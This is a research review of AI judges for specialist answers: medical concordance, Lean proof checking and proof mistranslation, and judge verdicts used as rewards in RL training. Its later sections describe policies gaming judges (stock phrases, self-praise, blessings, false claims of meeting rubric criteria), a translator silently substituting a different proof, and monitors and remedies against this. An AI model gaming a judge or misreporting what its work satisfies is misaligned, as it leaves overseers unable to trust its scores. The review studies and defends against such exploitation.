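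Considering each claim apart from the text around it could protect a judge from plausible explanations. It also shows a physician exactly which claim to check. But *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), written for the 2026 Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing, compared this method with a plain AI judge and found that the plain judge did better.

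The study used 40 real cases in which a Stanford physician had asked a specialist for written advice. GPT-4.1 wrote an answer to each, and three physicians decided whether that answer agreed with the specialist's. By majority vote, 20 of the 40 answers agreed.

The claim-by-claim method split each AI answer into about 25 claims and accepted the answer if the specialist's answer supported at least 80% of them. The plain judges read both answers and gave a single verdict. All four did better than the claim-by-claim method, and DeepSeek R1 did best. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores.

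| Method | Kappa with the physicians' majority | Correct verdicts | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 35 of 40 | 25% | 0% |
| Claim by claim | 0.40 | 28 of 40 | 40% | 20% |

With only 40 cases, the 95% intervals are wide: 0.47 to 0.90 for DeepSeek and 0.12 to 0.65 for the claim method. Even so, DeepSeek agreed with the physicians more than they agreed with one another on average, with a mean kappa of 0.60 compared with 0.50.

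The claim method probably did worse because it gave every claim equal weight. The physicians said one or two claims, such as whether to start a new drug, usually decided their verdict. An answer with 24 of 25 claims matching the specialist's reply scores 96% and passes, even if the other claim recommends the wrong drug.

Requiring support for every claim would catch the wrong drug, but it would also reject many good answers. Small error rates add up, as they do over the steps of a long proof. If the check wrongly rejected 2% of good claims, and these errors were independent, it would fail about 40% of good answers with 25 claims each. It would be better to identify the claims that matter most, but a physician would have to choose them or check the choice, much as with a rubric.

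The method also couldn't detect omissions, because it split only the AI's answer into claims. If the specialist recommended an urgent scan and the AI didn't mention one, there was no claim to mark as wrong. Splitting the specialist's reply as well would fix this.

The method also seems to have ignored claims that the specialists' replies didn't address, which made up 48.9% of the AI's claims. Only 41% of all claims had support, so if the unaddressed ones had counted, 24 of the 40 answers could hardly have met the 80% threshold, as the calculation above suggests they did. An answer could therefore pass even if it included several bad suggestions that the specialist never mentioned.

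Wu and colleagues checked claims against one specialist's advice, and a second specialist might reasonably have given different advice. They didn't use guidelines or medical research, which might address many of those additions. Their result is evidence against counting all claims equally, but it gives little evidence of how well a judge can check a single claim. As mentioned earlier, a judge that checked separate statements about hospital stays agreed with experts on 89% of them.

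### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, statements and proofs as code. A small core program then checks that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. If it accepts a complete proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions and Lean's basic axioms. A proof isn't complete if it adds its own axioms or contains the word `sorry`, which marks a step the author left out.

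Checking a proof in Lean removes the main weakness of an AI judge that reads proofs. Lean checks every step, including those the author calls standard, and neither confident wording nor the length of the proof makes it less reliable. Apart from faults in Lean itself, its false acceptance rate for the formal statement is zero.

Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what the author intended. For example, Lean's standard mathematical library defines any real number divided by zero as 0, which makes many proofs simpler. If a developer translated the `average_rating` function into Lean using real numbers, Lean would accept a proof that the average of an empty list is 0. That is the requested result, but the Python function crashes on an empty list. The proof is correct for the Lean function, but it doesn't show that the Python function does the same thing.

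A typing error can have a similar effect. In one case discussed in the Lean Zulip chat archive, OpenAI had published a problem along with a machine-written proof. One assumption in the formal version described the function $f$ instead of a second function, $g$. This made the problem much easier, but the proof was still valid for the statement as written.

Checking a statement usually takes far less time than checking its proof, because a result that takes one page to state may have a proof of several hundred pages. However, the reader also has to check the definitions that the statement relies on. An AI judge can help compare the formal and informal versions of the statement, but its verdict on whether they mean the same thing is still an opinion.

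### When the written proof makes a different argument

Even if the formal statement is right, a Lean proof may not confirm the proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain how the two can come apart when an AI system does the translating:

1. The system receives a written proof and a correct formal statement of the theorem.
2. It writes a Lean proof, using the written one as a guide.
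3. If Lean rejects the result, the system revises it and tries again.
4. It stops when Lean accepts a proof, whether or not that proof still follows the written argument.

GPT-6 Astra was asked to translate into Lean a flawed proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The proof factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong, since at $x = 0$ this product equals −1 and the polynomial equals 1. Astra instead used the correct factoring, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but Lean's acceptance doesn't show that the original proof was valid, because Lean checked a different proof.

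Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI's model needed about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and checking it took another 17. One lemma in the written paper gives the bound

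$$\lVert N^{-1}F\rVert_{C^m} \leq C_m\lVert F\rVert_{C^{m+4}}$$

while the closest result in the Lean code has $m+5$ in place of $m+4$. Both limit the size of a solution and its first $m$ derivatives, using the size of the input function $F$ and its derivatives. The Lean version needs information about one more derivative of $F$, so it is weaker. The written and formal proofs of another bound, on the effect of pressure, use different arguments and reach different results.

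These differences don't show that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to a mathematician who wants to learn from the written proof or use one of its lemmas, because Lean hasn't checked them.

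An AI judge may help find such differences. GPT-6 Astra identified both within three and a half minutes and cited the relevant pages and lines of code. However, the researchers had told it that they suspected a mistranslation and where to look, so the exchanges don't show how often it would find one unprompted or raise false alarms.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, because this is harder than deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. People can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code, although Bastounis and colleagues found this slow and delicate work.

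### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published a small set of results, each with a Lean proof, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October it published a much larger set with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. This set contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation in which an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

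OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. The company says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's later report credits outside experts.

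The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. This figure includes minor revisions and counts only what people had found and OpenAI had acted on within a day, so it isn't an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

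A formal proof that follows the written argument would have exposed the sign error. But as the polynomial example shows, an AI system might have corrected the error in the Lean version and left it in the manuscript. Readers therefore need to know which manuscripts have a Lean proof and how closely the proof follows the text.

Lean also can't show whether a result is new or important. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory, and considered only seven notable. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof, so a specialist still needs to read the other six before anyone relies on them.

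An ordinary AI judge is a poor substitute for a specialist mathematician. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release and being told that at least one of the most prominent results was "a serious hallucination". The model may be right, or it may have rejected a correct proof that it couldn't follow. A Lean proof would show that the result is true, provided mathematicians agree that the formal statement expresses the theorem correctly.

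## What happens when the judge's verdict is the training reward

A developer who uses an AI judge to evaluate a finished model can ask specialists to check some of the verdicts before relying on them. In training, the verdicts change the model before anyone has checked them. One proof-writing project discussed below produced 1,024 proofs for grading at each training step. The model also adapts to the judge, so a flaw in the judge that affects its verdict on one answer in a hundred at the start may affect nearly all answers later.

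### From verdict to reward

Most of the studies below train the policy (the model that is learning) with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Each step has four parts:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. The judge decides which of the rubric's criteria each answer meets.
3. A program turns those decisions into a reward for each answer.
4. The training algorithm makes answers above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely.

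Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe errors, so an answer earns those points by avoiding the error. GRPO then compares each reward $R_i$ with the others in its group:

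$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The answer's advantage, $A_i$, determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces or discourages that answer.

Suppose a rubric has three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the policy writes four answers that each meet only the first. A correct judge would give all four 0.5, and the policy would learn nothing from the group because the scores are tied. But the judge wrongly decides that one answer also meets the second criterion and gives it 0.8. The average is then 0.575 and the standard deviation about 0.13. That answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58, so everything the policy learns from this group comes from the judge's mistake.

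A smaller mistake, such as wrongly crediting the 2-point criterion instead, would have done just as much harm. The advantages would still be +1.73 and −0.58, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference. If the judge had made the same mistake with all four answers, they would have tied again. Uniform leniency therefore doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction, though it also removes any reward for meeting the criterion. The danger is a judge that is lenient with only some kinds of answer.

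### Random errors and consistent ones

Suppose the second judge in the hundred-answer example made its errors at random. A good answer would earn a reward 94% of the time and a bad one 52% of the time. The policy would still improve, but more slowly than with a perfect judge, because the wrongly rewarded answers would share no feature for training to reinforce.

Now suppose the judge accepts every bad answer that opens with a confident summary, and 52% of bad answers happen to do so. Its error rates are the same as before, but the policy can earn a reward on any question by opening its answer with a confident summary.

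Experiments reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) fit this account. Random errors in up to 15% of pass-or-fail rewards did little harm when they affected whole groups of answers, but errors on individual answers lowered the final result. When a checker always accepted the word "python", the policy's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy didn't exploit the same kind of flaw when the flaw worked only half the time.

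### Which flaw a policy finds first

A policy can't exploit a flaw in the judge unless it sometimes writes the kind of answer that triggers it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore multiply how often the policy writes a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. If a policy writes 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time produces about three false rewards per step, while one that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time produces about two.

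They tested this with a small policy, seven judges and mathematics problems with known answers. The patterns included a lone "{" and the words "Thought process:", which some judges accepted as correct answers. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest product, but in only 6 was it also the one that fooled the judge most often.

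A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited in training. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one of three.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. If the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5, but if it accepts six, each has an advantage of only about 0.5. On a hard problem, a wrong answer that the judge accepts may be the only one rewarded. Specialist tasks are often hard in this sense, so they may be especially exposed to exploitation.

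The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. The original policy produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its fine-tuning data. Without the planted patterns, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps.

### A weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, studied naturally occurring flaws. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the model's answers against the same rubrics but did not affect the reward.

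Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. They also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The untrained model scored 0.214.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
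| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21%, no rise |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28%, no rise |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.319 (step 350) |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The rise from 39% to 65% doesn't prove growing exploitation by itself. As a policy runs out of real improvements, ordinary grading mistakes make up more of whatever the judge newly credits. The scores are better evidence. With the weak judge, the panel's medical score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising. The HealthBench score also peaked and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper says a quarter, but its published scores give 19%.)

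Even so, the policy trained with the weak judge finished well above the untrained model. The main problem with the weak judge was that the second half of training either did not improve the policy or made it slightly worse, and the judge's own scores did not show this. Rejected credits rose in the same way for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds. Suppose a criterion requires a reply to name both fever and a stiff neck as warning signs:

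- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement, as if the reply mentioned only fever.
- In 34.6%, it credited something the reply left unsaid, as if the reply only advised watching for signs of meningitis.
- In 29.4%, it accepted a loose match, as if the reply mentioned fever and neck pain from bad posture.

The weak judge made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. GPT-5.4 described the errors and a smaller model sorted them into categories, so this breakdown also depends on AI judgment.

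### A better judge with the same rubric

A strong judge still rewarded answers that looked worse overall. On 500 medical prompts, the panel models compared the untrained model's answers with those of the policy trained with the strong judge. They preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

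| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably account for much of this. About 90% of their weight went to including particular content, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. The policy's answers nearly tripled in length, and the number of false claims rose with the number of claims. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training, because a better judge can't supply a criterion the rubric lacks.

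The comparison may exaggerate the decline because the models were instructed to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

The panel's verdicts are also open to question because its members are AI models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels from human experts in each field. The three members had macro F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81, which the researchers consider similar to agreement between human graders. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science.

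These results support the finding that GPT-4o-mini was the worse judge. But the strong judge matched the experts as well as the panel members did, so some of the 15–21% of credits that the panel rejected may have been right. The expert labels also covered answers by older GPT-4 models, so they don't show how well the panel grades answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a judge.

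### Planting a known bias

Ordinary judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a policy begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced their own bias by adding 0.5 to an answer's score whenever it contained a chosen feature. This was a large bonus, since they counted any score above 0.5 as success. The features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a fixed format. They tested each one on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks, and Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

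| Training on HealthBench | HealthBench score | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | |
| No added bias | 47.4 | |
| Bonus for blessings | 43.2 | Step 68 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 | Step 91 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | Step 460 |

Policies that learned to exploit blessings or particular words lost most of the improvement they would otherwise have made. The policy that learned to praise itself ended up worse than the untrained model. Self-praise was also the last of the three to appear, so a trial run of 300 steps would have missed the most harmful one. The researchers think it appeared late because it was more common in bad answers early on, so learning to answer well discouraged it.

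They also built an AI agent that looks for the start of exploitation by comparing early and late answers in the training log. It is given only the prompts, rubrics, answers and visible scores. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps across six runs, while simpler monitors that read one step at a time missed the exploitation in three of them. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

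### Remedies during training

A policy that learns one trick for satisfying a fixed rubric can collect the same reward at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this harder by leaving out a random part of each rubric at each step. The judge scores all answers in a group on the same remaining criteria. In the worked example, leaving out the 3-point criterion would leave the four answers tied, so the policy would learn nothing from the judge's mistake. An answer that is better on many criteria keeps its advantage whichever ones are left out.

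The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the models' answers to separate benchmark questions every 20 steps. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8B model, first at the best checkpoint, then averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
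| About half the criteria left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late scores by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. For smaller models, the effect of the same setting ranged from zero to about 3 points. But the best scores hardly changed, so dropout mostly protects a developer who trains for too long. Stopping the science run at its best checkpoint without dropout would have given 67.5, ten points more than the late average with dropout. Finding that checkpoint requires a second judge. Claude costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, but a developer needs it only for occasional checks.

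Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's answers lowered the late medical score to 27.0, perhaps because it concentrates the reward on the criteria the policy has learned to exploit.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood rises as the policy learns what the rubric requires, and with the weak judge it stopped rising or began to fall at about the time the panel's score peaked. Using this signal helped slightly on the medical runs, where the chosen checkpoint scored at most 0.13 points out of 100 below the peak on the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below for the checkpoint that the training judge scored highest.

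Blocking a known trick is less effective. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a simple rule to reject one pattern, and each time the policy exploited a different one. They had predicted the new pattern in three of the four runs.

Another remedy is to make the judge quote evidence from the answer. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the policy increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the required derivation was missing, and the judge sometimes gave these answers high scores. The scores fell when a judge had to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each criterion. The researchers applied this requirement after the fact to measure the problem, so the result doesn't show how a policy would respond if trained under it.

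*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) changes the training algorithm instead. Its method discourages updates that lead to regions where small changes in the policy cause large changes in reward. When a small AI judge graded answers to school mathematics problems, a policy trained without the method learned to raise its scores by adding extra brackets and HTML tags, and its accuracy peaked early. The method largely prevented this, and a weaker judge with the method produced the same result as a stronger judge without it. A standard penalty for straying from the original model also helped, but led to lower final accuracy.

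### Rewards for proofs

The most successful use of AI verdicts as rewards for specialist work is in proof writing. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first had mathematicians score machine-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a judge to predict those scores without a reference solution. If the mathematician's score was $s$ and the judge's was $s'$, the judge's reward was $1-|s'-s|$.

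A judge could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. The researchers therefore had experts rate the judge's explanations, and trained a second judge to check whether the faults the first one reported were real. When this check was part of the reward, the average quality of the explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate. The second judge produced both those quality ratings and part of the reward, so some of the increase may reflect the first judge learning to satisfy it.

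The policy had to write a proof and then assess it. Leaving aside a check on format, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

A worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if the policy accurately assesses it as worthless, and 0 if the policy rates it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so the policy gains some reward by reporting errors but much more by fixing them.

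As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The researchers had the judge examine each proof many times, used the second judge to check the faults it reported, and gave the proof the lowest score that enough confirmed reports supported. This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds, and the researchers say its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. It can catch a fault that the judge finds only occasionally, but a proof whose faults the judge never finds gets a perfect score, which is then used to train the next judge.

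Experts graded the final system's best proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. This is strong evidence that a policy trained on AI verdicts can learn to write proofs that mathematicians accept. The results depended on generating dozens of candidate proofs per problem and checking each up to 64 times, so they don't show how often a single attempt is right.

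In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used a much cheaper judge to train a 4B model. GPT-OSS-20B graded each proof from 0 to 7, using marking schemes that Gemini 3 Pro had written. The table shows the scores before and after this stage of training.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ProofBench | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| IMO-ProofBench | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 57.5% | 67.5% |

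Gemini 3 Pro graded the two proof benchmarks. The marking schemes used in training followed ProofBench's method, so part of the gain on ProofBench may come from learning that style of marking. Scores on IMO-ProofBench barely changed. The ten-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is more convincing because its problems have final answers that can be checked, so a lenient proof judge can't explain it. The policy had also not trained on such questions.

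An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs and found no clear reward hacking. The evaluator agreed with Gemini's grades on most problems, though Gemini's were occasionally higher. On one olympiad problem, Gemini gave a long calculation containing an algebraic error a much higher score than the evaluator did. The comparison covered only Gemini's grades, not those of GPT-OSS-20B, the judge that had supplied the training rewards.

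*JURY-RL* (2026) compares an AI judge with the proof checker Lean as a source of rewards. The model being trained answers each problem several times, and its most common answer earns the full reward only if Lean verifies it. The AI judge accepted 96.1% of the correct answers, but about one in four of the answers it accepted was wrong (75.9% precision). The F1 scores were nearly equal, at 86.2% for Lean and 84.8% for the judge. Yet the model improved steadily when trained with Lean, while its performance with the judge was erratic and ended lower. The researchers attribute this to Lean's higher precision, which the F1 scores obscure.

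### Rewards for code

Developers usually train coding models with tests, which can also reward wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) audited two public benchmarks used for training and found that 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The study also trained a policy with such tests to see whether it would exploit them. Reward for wrong programs stayed flat, and the policy still improved.

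*Checking the Checkers* places results for tests and AI judges side by side.

| Source of the reward | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Some wrong programs always pass | Training reward 8.37 points too high, accuracy on new problems almost unchanged |
| AI judge | Certain stock phrases always pass | 94% of outputs became "Thought Process:" |
| AI judge, pass or fail | The policy finds a flaw by itself | Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs |

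The result for tests may come from the same experiment as the leaky-test study. The collapse in the last row occurred on mathematics problems, so the table isn't a controlled comparison of tests and judges for code. It still suggests why the results differ. A weak test accepts a particular wrong program for one task, and learning that program doesn't help with the next task, whereas a phrase that fools an AI judge may work on every question.

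Tests lose this protection when the software that runs them has a general flaw. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes checkers that treat printed text as proof that a program works, or accept the first number in a response. In its experiments, simple search methods reliably found such bugs, so the paper recommends attacking the checker before training starts.

### Rewards for legal work

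The evidence for law is indirect. Mahmoud and colleagues mention PRBench, a benchmark with expert rubrics for professional reasoning in fields such as law, but they trained only on medicine and science. AI judges of legal answers make at least one of the errors that the policies in that study exploited. In the Korean civil cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave credit for legal concepts that were similar to the right one but not the same.

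The Polish exam, in which GPT-4o passed three scripts that the official committee failed, shows how such a judge might steer training. If one policy had written all three as a group and the marks had been the rewards, their advantages would have been:

| Script by | Committee's marks | GPT-4o's marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.97 | +0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.40 | +1.14 |
| Bielik 11B | −1.38 | −1.30 |

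GRPO subtracts the group's average mark, which cancels out GPT-4o's general leniency. Both sets of marks would discourage the worst script about equally, but GPT-4o's marks would most strongly reinforce Claude's script rather than GPT-4.1's, although Claude's cited articles that don't exist.
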